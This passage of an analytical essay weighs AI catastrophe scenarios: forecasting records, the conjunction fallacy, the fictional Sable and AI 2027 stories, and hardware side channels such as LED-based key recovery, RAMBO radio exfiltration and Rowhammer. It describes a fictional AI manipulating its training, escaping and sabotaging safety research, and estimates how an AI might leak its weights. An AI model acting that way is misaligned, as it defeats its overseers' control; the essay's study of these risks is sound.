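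Yudkowsky's main worry is that people let a film determine which possibility they discuss. The future could go in an enormous number of ways, and most of the work of finding the right one is narrowing them down to a few worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work and taken a scriptwriter's choice instead. Yudkowsky admits to doing something similar. When someone used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to argue that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, he replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

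A sceptic can still reasonably cite the resemblance to science fiction as a reason to give less weight to opinion polls about AI danger. If many people fear AI because they have seen the films, the number who fear it is weak evidence of danger. But this doesn't answer people who fear AI for other reasons, and films may equally have led some people to dismiss the subject as silly.

### The predictions that failed

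A better reason to distrust claims that sound like science fiction is that most of them predict something very unlike the present fairly soon, and most such predictions have been wrong. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. Around the time of the first Moon landings, the airline Pan Am took the names of more than 90,000 people who wanted to fly to the Moon. It went out of business in 1991 without having flown anyone there.

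A NASA (2013) magazine article on Clarke and the writers of his generation counts communications satellites among their successes. It also lists cities under bubbles, high-speed moving pavements and robots that nobody could tell from humans, all of which remained fiction. None of these writers predicted the small computers that are now everywhere. The vividness of an idea was therefore no guide to whether it would come true.

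Lists of visionaries who were proved right leave out the ones who were wrong. Suppose experts dismiss a thousand ideas as fantastic and twenty later turn out to work (the numbers are only illustrative). A book about those twenty would make the experts look blind, although they were right 98 per cent of the time. Clarke's examples have this defect, and so does his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Isaac Asimov proposed a corollary in 1977, that when the public fervently supports an idea such scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Neither rule helps much with AI, because distinguished scientists disagree with one another about it.

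However, a low rate of success is not always reassuring. If each of the thousand ideas were a way for civilisation to end, twenty successes would be far too many. The record of failed predictions is a good reason to give any one startling claim a low probability at first and to ask for evidence, but it does not justify giving the claim no probability or ignoring the evidence when it comes.

### What forecasters expected of AI

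Famous quotations are poor evidence of how well people judge such claims, because someone chose them after the event. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions in 2022, provides a fairer record. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions settled so far.

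Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

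The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million. These forecasters underestimated software but overestimated industrial plant, so they did not underestimate new technology in general, though two green technologies are not many to generalise from.

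Another result gives sceptics some support. A rule that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters, and so did one that extended the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen works well for most things over three years, but for AI it would have been badly wrong.

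The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the early questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so none of this vindicates people who expect a catastrophe.

Forecasters continued to be surprised after the Olympiad result. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported the views of 339 experts on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance by 2040. OpenAI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

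Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters then put the chance of another such solution by the end of the year at 10 per cent. Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers compiled it, confirmed that it proved the right statement, and ran it through several independent checking programs. They certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

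In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to help it. He was illustrating a danger, not forecasting one, so the fact that this hasn't happened counts for little. Yudkowsky responded to the news by calling the hypothesis the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. Williams allows that he may be right, but thinks it equally possible that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that an AI could prove the hardest theorems while struggling to plan a wedding.

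In mathematics, AI has repeatedly done things that people thought were far-fetched. Sceptics should therefore trust their sense of what is far-fetched less than they did in 2022 when they judge what AI can work out by thinking. The evidence is much weaker for things an AI would have to build, where the tournament's forecasts erred by expecting too much. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He uses the comparison to explain why he expected driverless cars to spread slowly, city by city and regulation by regulation.

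### Doing the sums

A claim about a future machine can sometimes be checked before anyone can build the machine. Exploratory engineering is the practice of working out from known physics whether such a technology could be built.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, did this for space travel in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards, and he showed that, leaving aside gravity and air resistance, its final speed depends on only two things:

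final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the fuel a rocket needs rises steeply as its exhaust gets slower. In rounded modern values, escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket's starting mass must be e^(11.2/4.4), or about 13, times its final mass. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre a second, it would have to be e^11.2, or about 73,000, times the final mass. Tsiolkovsky concluded that a rocket could escape the Earth on liquid fuel but not on gunpowder, 41 years before any rocket reached space.

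Clarke did something similar in 1945. A satellite takes longer to circle the Earth the farther away it is, and at a height of about 36,000 kilometres it takes exactly a day. A satellite at that height above the equator stays over the same spot on the ground. Clarke saw that three of them, evenly spaced, could relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. The first satellite in such an orbit was launched about 19 years later.

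The physicist Richard Feynman asked in 1959 how small people could make things. He estimated that all the books ever written held about 10^15 bits of information. If each bit took up 100 atoms, they would fit in a cube of 10^17 atoms, one two-hundredth of an inch wide, about the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He knew the estimate was cautious because living cells already store a bit in about fifty atoms of DNA.

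Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to support their views on molecular machines in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of their online supplement. They note that the storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimetres across and holds one fifty-seventh of Feynman's library. They call his calculation remarkably prescient, and it was prescient about the direction of progress. But if that element is a cube, it stores information about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's speck, even after more than sixty years of work by one of the world's richest industries.

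That gap shows the main limit of the method, which can establish that something is possible but not when it will exist or what it will cost. Charles Babbage had correctly worked out the principles of a computer by the early nineteenth century, a hundred years before the machine was practical. In Clarke's telling, he failed to finish one because nobody could yet cut cogs precisely enough, and a biographer wrote after his death that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever.

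The method is also more reliable when it shows that an absurd-sounding idea could work than when it finds only that no known mechanism would work. Tsiolkovsky's answer was safe because it relied only on laws of motion that physicists had tested for two centuries. A careful engineer in 1890 who examined Clarke's two lumps of metal would have done the sums correctly and still concluded that they could not explode.

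### How hard would it be for an AI?

Some writers about AI expect machines to invent a great deal very quickly. Ajeya Cotra predicts that a year or two after superhuman AIs take over research, they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies" such as spacecraft that approach the speed of light. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divides this reasoning into two claims. The first is that automating AI research would soon produce AIs far better than human experts, which the group finds quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers could then build almost anything within a few years. The group points out that hardly anyone has tried to work out whether the second claim is true, although some things are obviously harder to make than others, as nuclear weapons are harder to make than axes, whoever makes them.

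In July 2026 it proposed that some researchers should find out, in three steps:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onwards.
2. State assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they think, how much computing each needs, and what robots or other equipment they control.
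3. Estimate how long those AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Researchers could then change the assumptions and see how the answer moved, for instance by making the AIs think a hundred times faster.

One objection is that people have done this already. Economists have estimated how much AI could speed up growth, but Epoch AI replies that a figure for national income does not show whether an AI could build a particular weapon. Other writers point out that fruit-fly populations double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but not that an AI's factories would. Exploratory engineers come closest. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used an old design for a self-copying probe to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle every galaxy it can reach. But exploratory engineers usually don't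 specify who would do the engineering. Epoch AI knew of only one public study that added explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

Others object that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to mean anything. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and Clarke's on satellites as counterexamples. It concedes that it chose examples that suit its case, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were counted. It adds that showing a plausible way to build something is easier than predicting when it will be built.

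The objection closest to Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests starting with something people can model, such as a billion AIs each as good as the best human experts. If those could build a given technology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too, and nobody would need to know how the cleverer ones think. This is a good answer, but it can't establish what a superintelligence would be unable to do. If people estimated that a billion expert-level AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed by a method they had not considered. Epoch AI claims only that a negative result would show people which abilities they disagree about.

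The proposal would help most with the complaint that AI scenarios rely on machines nobody has built. A sceptic and a believer in self-copying factories could at least compare estimates of how much labour, equipment and time the factories would take, and see which assumption they disagree on. The proposal could do much less about a route of attack that nobody has thought of, because its first step is to name the technology.

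## What a detailed scenario can and cannot show

Adding a technology, a date or a method to a claim makes it easier to check but less likely to be true. "An AI takes over the world" is at least as probable as "an AI takes over the world after a plague in 2030", because an AI could take over in many other ways. Readers often find the longer claim more likely because it gives them something to picture.

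### Linda and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, is judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim it contains.

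Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. They asked 119 others to rate how likely each statement was, and 82 per cent still rated the detailed one higher. When another group had to bet on one of the statements for a chance to win $10, the share who made the error fell to 56 per cent. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error.

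In July 1982 the two psychologists tried something similar on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high.

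The forecasters have a partial defence, since none of them saw both versions and so none contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may also have reminded the second group of a way for relations to collapse that the first group had overlooked. If so, 0.47 per cent might have been reasonable and 0.14 per cent too low. The experiment shows that two similar groups gave estimates that could not both have been right, but not which estimate was closer to the truth.

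Much of a scenario's persuasiveness seems to come from plausible causal links between its details, and a good scenario has one in almost every paragraph. In another test, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, the share fell to 29 per cent.

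### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11 per cent.

A reader who judges each of ten steps in a story to be probable can mistakenly conclude that the whole story is probable.

A sceptic can misuse this calculation by splitting a story into more and more steps and giving each one 80 per cent. If a step with an 80 per cent chance is split into two, each should get about 89 per cent, so that their combined chance is still 80 per cent.

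The 11 per cent is also the chance that the story happens as told, with the AI's first method working at every step. The chance of the outcome may be much higher. Suppose that at every step the AI has a second method, which also has an 80 per cent chance of working if the first fails. Each step then succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and the AI gets to the end with a probability of 0.96^10, or about 66 per cent. The chance of the outcome therefore depends heavily on whether such fallbacks exist and would still work after a failed first attempt.

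### When nobody has told a story

Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by imagining scenarios favours outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps. People tend to underrate equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Underrating such outcomes is the opposite error to the conjunction fallacy. It matters for AI catastrophe because many small chances can add up to a large one, as in the earlier calculation with twenty routes.

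Doctors make this error too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition, so their answers had to add up to 100 per cent.

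Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. Those with the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69 per cent in total, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for doctors with the short list. Breaking a broad possibility into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, made it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The theory also implies that unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

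Unpacking can also push estimates too high. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for dying later within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the estimates added up to 164 per cent.

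Someone who can't think of a way a computer program could kill everyone may underestimate the risk, much like a doctor with the short list. A list of twenty ways would correct that mistake but might lead them to overestimate the risk instead, particularly if "people stop it" stays on the list as a single vague item. A fair comparison would also name the ways in which people might notice, resist or recover. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advised doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail.

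### The story of Sable

The fictional part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins in the near future, when a company named Galvanic finishes training an AI, Sable. Unlike most current systems, Sable remembers what it learns and works as one mind across many processors. It subtly influences its own training, escapes from the company and builds strength in secret. A plague then leaves the world weaker for years. By the end, Sable is a superintelligence that boils the oceans to cool its machines and takes apart stars for their energy.

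In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story is not a prediction. Each choice in it may look plausible, they write, but a few choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. They therefore show Sable with several options where they can, and say that the plot follows one of them arbitrarily. They want readers to see that blocking the chosen option would not have saved anyone.

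They also suggest other ways the scenario could begin. AI progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better method, or AIs might improve slowly, without any breakthrough, until they are strong enough to win. AI in Context describes a further variation in its account of the differences between the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling. In the retelling, Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of today's language models. It reasons in text, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights (the numbers set during training), and it is still dangerous.

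These variations are good evidence that the story doesn't depend on Sable's design, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on how people respond. An author who invents both the AI's options and the opposition can always make the options work. Kraus's complaint that the world barely reacts to Sable applies to any version in which governments keep blaming human hackers for its cyberattacks.

Yudkowsky and Soares could have made the story shorter and stranger. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) describes the published version as especially slow and comprehensible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be full of odd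 details that would look absurd in fiction, as social media would have to most people in 1925.

That may be true, but it makes the story hard to use as evidence. If the story sounds believable, that is partly because its writers left out the strange things they expect to happen. If a reader finds it unbelievable, the writers can reply that the truth would be even stranger.

The ending, with its boiling oceans, is the part that sounds most like science fiction. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that it was the authors' best guess at what physics allows. They cannot say which machines a superintelligence would build, but they think it is much easier to predict that its technology would come close to the physical limits. They also wanted to convey how far the consequences could spread beyond Earth. They say it doesn't really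 matter how close to the limits the technology gets.

Humanity has already lost by the time a star is taken apart in the plot. Proving that nobody could ever do this would therefore expose a fault in the ending, but not in the account of who would win. Still, the ending may have put off some readers who would have accepted the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who is unpersuaded to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They say that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is worth doing, but the sceptics already dispute the claim that a less powerful AI is unrealistic.

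### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors did intend AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* as a prediction, with the stated aim of "predictive accuracy". They wrote it one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, and when they reached the end they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it livelier.

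In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and China steals one of its models. Staff find signs that a later model is sabotaging safety research, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. If it doesn't, the story leads to the extinction passage that Pinker quoted. The scenario also has a more hopeful ending, written afterwards, in which OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design.

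Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said on episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that for the main points, such as timing and how far governments would get involved, the team wrote roughly what they thought most likely. They knew that many of the details were improbable. For example, they had to give the AI specific goals, and Lifland recalled assigning the ones they chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

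Always choosing the most likely event would not have solved this problem. Lifland imagined that something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include an extraordinary event. But the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67 per cent, so a story without any would be misleadingly calm.

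Lifland also thought a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. He thought many of his co-authors had put the chance close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. They were much surer that the AI would already be in control by the time it killed everyone in the story. The passage Pinker quoted does not show this difference in confidence, because it describes the killing as flatly as everything else.

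The title *AI 2027* caused a similar misunderstanding. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match the best human experts at nearly everything, but they spread the chances over many later years, so their median, the date by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance, was later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 by January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for AI that could code by itself had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that such reports compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

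They have since moved some dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved one median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The forecasters also grade their scenario against events. In February they put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in August, in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), at 70 to 90 per cent. They judged their section on automated coding very accurate. They had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and their biggest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

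Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, criticised the format on the Reboot podcast *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* soon after publication. The authors had done research, but she told the host, Jessica, that the narrative details made it hard to see "what exactly they throw their weight behind". She could not easily tell which claims rested on which research. Jessica expected that if an event predicted for a certain month did not happen, the authors would say the general trend still held.

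*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, largely concedes Huang's point. It admits that a scenario does not separate confident claims from guesses, or show which details the conclusion needs. A story has to follow one path, and it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". The project tried to make up for this with footnotes and supplements, though a reader caught up in the plot may not read them.

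Jessica's prediction was only partly right. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have published their misses, which is more than most forecasters do. But they summarise the results mainly as a speed, such as 65 or 90 per cent of the predicted pace, so many missed dates can be treated as delays rather than errors. The grades so far also cover only the early part of the scenario. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and the takeover comes after that. Accurate predictions about coding tools are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity.

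### What writing a scenario is good for

Writing a detailed scenario can expose gaps that a general description hides, because the writer has to say what happens next. While working on a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. The team realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word, and that much of the technology for this did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They had also tried to write a hopeful ending for *AI 2027* in which people had longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not make the international politics believable. This doesn't prove that such an ending is impossible, but it showed them that the assumption about international politics needed work.

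Scenarios also prompt people to prepare. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and in July 2026 the group behind the scenario published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Writers can also offer several futures so that readers do not fix on one. The think tank CFG presented five AI scenarios, ranging from stalled progress to rapid self-improvement, and used them to identify decisions that governments would face.

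A scenario cannot show how likely it is, since a story with no contradictions may still be extremely unlikely. Writing one may also make the writer more confident without providing any new evidence. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which a client should require but not treat as enough reason to hire the builder.

An outcome is at least as likely as any story that ends in it. If the ten-step story above really has an 11 per cent chance, the outcome's chance is at least 11 per cent. But the 80 per cent figure for each step has to come from outside the story, such as from experiments, past cases or engineering estimates.

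### What it takes to refute one

If a critic shows that one step in a story is impossible, the story is refuted. How much this weakens the general claim depends on whether other routes need the same step. Suppose someone gives a superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of defeating humanity, and 1 percentage point of that comes from a particular story. Ruling out that story lowers the total only to about 29 per cent. If every route needed the impossible step, such as acquiring any means of acting on the world, the total would fall to zero.

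Many refuted stories should count for more, but how much depends on how often a story would survive if the general claim were true. Imagine a person who starts at 50 per cent. They think that if the claim is true, one carefully written story in ten would stand up to expert criticism, and that if it is false, none would. After ten independent stories have failed, Bayes's rule gives

0.9^10 ÷ (0.9^10 + 1) ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

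If they expected only one story in a hundred to survive even if the claim were true, the same ten failures would lower their confidence only to about 47 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to this second person, since they think the real route would probably be one that people could not describe. Their view is consistent, but it means that a surviving story should not be their main reason for believing the claim, and they say it isn't.

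The ten failures count this much only if the stories were serious attempts by capable people. We would learn almost nothing from ten bad film plots, or from ten accounts that left out the crucial step because it was dangerous to publish.

The reasons for the failures can matter more than their number. If one story fails because its author misunderstood banking and another because a machine would overheat, a better author might fix both. But if many stories fail because the AI needs months of experiments that people would notice, the critics have found an obstacle that probably applies to stories nobody has written yet. Defenders would then have to explain how an AI could get round it.

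## Weaknesses that designers' models leave out

Computer chip designers break a system into small parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and use each finished part as a building block in something larger. They don't work out how every piece of metal and silicon affects every other. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, explains that this would take a set of linked equations covering the whole device, which the designer would have to consider at every step. When a chip is designed in parts, a programmer writing software for it can think of its memory as a row of numbered boxes, each holding whatever a program last put in it.

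The boxes are a simplified model. Real memory consists of tiny electric charges that leak away, draw current and give off radio waves. Programmers can usually ignore this because engineers make the memory behave like boxes. But an attacker can use anything the device physically does, including what the model omits. Security researchers have published many attacks of this kind, and Yudkowsky's quiz show made a few of them popular in arguments about AI. Such attacks are the best-documented support for his premise that there are ways to defeat people that depend on facts people do not know.

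### A key in a flicker of light

A side channel is a physical by-product of a computation, such as power use or light, that reveals information the designers meant to keep secret. A burglar who listens to the clicks inside a safe uses a similar by-product.

In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, Nassi, Iluz and colleagues (2023) recovered secret encryption keys by filming the small light that shows a device is switched on. The power a processor draws varies slightly with what it is doing. In many devices the light shares the processor's power line, with nothing to smooth the supply, so its brightness varies too, though far too little for anyone to see. A recording of the light can show when each encryption operation begins and ends. In some flawed encryption software, the time an operation takes depends on secret numbers, so an attacker with enough timings can work out the key.

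Ordinary video takes 60 pictures a second, which is much too slow for this. But most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor one row after another, so each row records a slightly later moment. If the light fills the whole picture, every row is a separate measurement of its brightness. This raised the rate on an iPhone 13 Pro Max from 60 measurements a second to about 60,000.

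The camera still misses part of what happens. The researchers pointed a Samsung phone at a test light that switched on or off every 0.25 milliseconds, and counted 39 of these intervals in one picture. The camera had therefore been scanning for

39 × 0.25 = 9.75 milliseconds

out of the 16.7 milliseconds between one picture and the next, and had recorded nothing for the other 7.

Nassi and colleagues used the iPhone to recover a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the USB hub that was charging the Galaxy. They also recovered a 256-bit key from a smart card, using an internet-connected security camera 16 metres from the card reader.

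Both attacks needed fairly unusual conditions. The attacker had to bring a phone into the room or take over a nearby camera that could zoom in on the light. Hackread reported that the security camera needed a direct line of sight and 65 minutes of recording. The encryption software also had to contain one of two flaws that other researchers found in 2020 and 2022. Nassi and colleagues say that the weakness comes from this software, not from the light, and that the best protection is to keep the software up to date, though nobody can be sure the newest software has no undiscovered flaws. Manufacturers could also steady the light with a capacitor, and owners can cover it with black tape.

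Specialists already knew the general danger. MIT CSAIL's *Extracting Secret Keys from a Device's Power LED Using COTS Video Cameras* dates the first published timing attack to 1996, attacks using power consumption and electromagnetic radiation to 1998 and later, and one using sound to 2014. Researchers had been discussing power lights for about twenty years. An expert in 2022 could have confidently predicted that secrets would keep leaking through physical by-products, but would probably not have thought of the speakers.

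### Memory as a radio transmitter

Organisations with very sensitive data sometimes keep a computer "air-gapped", meaning disconnected from every network. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, showed that malicious software on such a computer can still send data out by radio, even if the computer has no radio equipment. Whenever a program uses the computer's memory, current in the memory's wiring gives off weak radio waves. The malicious software can time its use of the memory so that these waves carry data, which somebody nearby can pick up with a simple aerial and a software-controlled receiver.

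Unlike the power-light attack, which picks up a signal that the device gives off by accident, this attack uses a program that sends the signal on purpose. The attacker must therefore already have got malicious software onto the isolated computer, and must have a receiver within range. Guri also proposes countermeasures.

The method carries about 1,000 bits a second, so it could send a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second and a page of text in less than half a minute. If the numbers that make up an AI fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, an AI trying to escape this way would need 8 × 10^9 seconds, about 250 years, to send them all. The AI could use the method to contact an accomplice, but only if the accomplice were already listening. The AI would also need permission to run its own programs, because the calculations that produce its words use memory in a largely fixed pattern.

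### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charges leak, so the computer has to refresh every row many times a second. It has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Repeatedly opening and closing one row disturbs the charges in neighboring rows, and if a cell there loses too much charge before its next refresh, a 1 can become a 0. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

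*RowHammer* (2016) summarises the experiments that brought the Rowhammer effect to public attention in 2014. Onur Mutlu and his colleagues tested 129 memory modules made since 2008 and found the effect in 110 of them. A program with no special permissions could cause it. Computers keep programs apart by giving each its own area of memory, but with Rowhammer a program could change another program's data while using only its own memory. If the changed bit is part of a record of permissions, the attacker may gain control of the whole machine. Google researchers demonstrated such an attack in 2015.

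Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that some people in the industry knew about the problem by 2012, and that a conference rejected his group's paper on it in 2013. Manufacturers later added a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that a program is opening unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. They claimed that their new DDR4 chips were free of Rowhammer, but in 2020 Mutlu and others showed that an attacker could get past the defence by hammering many rows at once. The underlying problem also got worse as cells shrank. By 2023 about 10,000 openings could be enough to flip a bit, far fewer than a decade earlier.

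The next generation of memory, DDR5, has a stronger version of the same defence. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, still flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tried, and took full control of an ordinary computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), which reported the work that September, says that the modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and that the chips' built-in error correction did not stop the attack. The researchers first had to discover how the manufacturer's secret defence worked. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that this takes specialised test equipment, and concludes that present defences make attacks harder but not impossible.

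Researchers have also attacked graphics processors, the chips that run most large AIs. *GPUHammer* (2025) explains that these seemed harder to attack, partly because their memory is refreshed more often than a computer's main memory and may have secret defences. The researchers still flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports two attacks that started in the graphics card's memory and took over the whole computer. They worked only when a feature that restricts which memory the card can reach was off, as it is by default. A third attack soon succeeded with the feature on. According to Tom's Hardware, most of the 25 tested cards with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable, but researchers could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7.

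NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single wrong bit in a block of data. This was good advice while attacks produced only a few scattered errors. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 500 and 23,500 times as many flipped bits as earlier attacks on graphics cards. With so many errors, two or three sometimes landed in the same block, which is more than the card can repair. This made it practical to crash or take over a card with error correction on. The researchers had told NVIDIA and the large cloud companies in April. One of the cards they tested was the A6000, so the recommended defence failed on unchanged hardware about fourteen months after the first attack, because attackers had become better at using a known effect.

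### What a proof of security proves

It is possible to prove mathematically that some programs never change a certain area of memory, and AIs can now write proofs of this general kind. The Rowhammer attack illustrates what such a proof guarantees.

Imagine a memory with 100 rows. A program may write only to rows 1 to 50, and row 51 holds a list of what each program is allowed to do. To prove that the program never changes the list, a mathematician goes through its instructions and shows that none of them can write to row 51. The proof also needs an assumption about the hardware, namely that using one row leaves every other row as it was. The theorem is then:

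If using one row never changes another row, then the program never changes row 51.

Now suppose the program reads row 50 many times in a fraction of a second, and a bit flips in row 51, although no instruction wrote to that row. The proof still contains no mistake, because the theorem covers only cases where the assumption holds.

| Does the hardware assumption hold? | Does row 51 stay the same? | Does the theorem allow this? |
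|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
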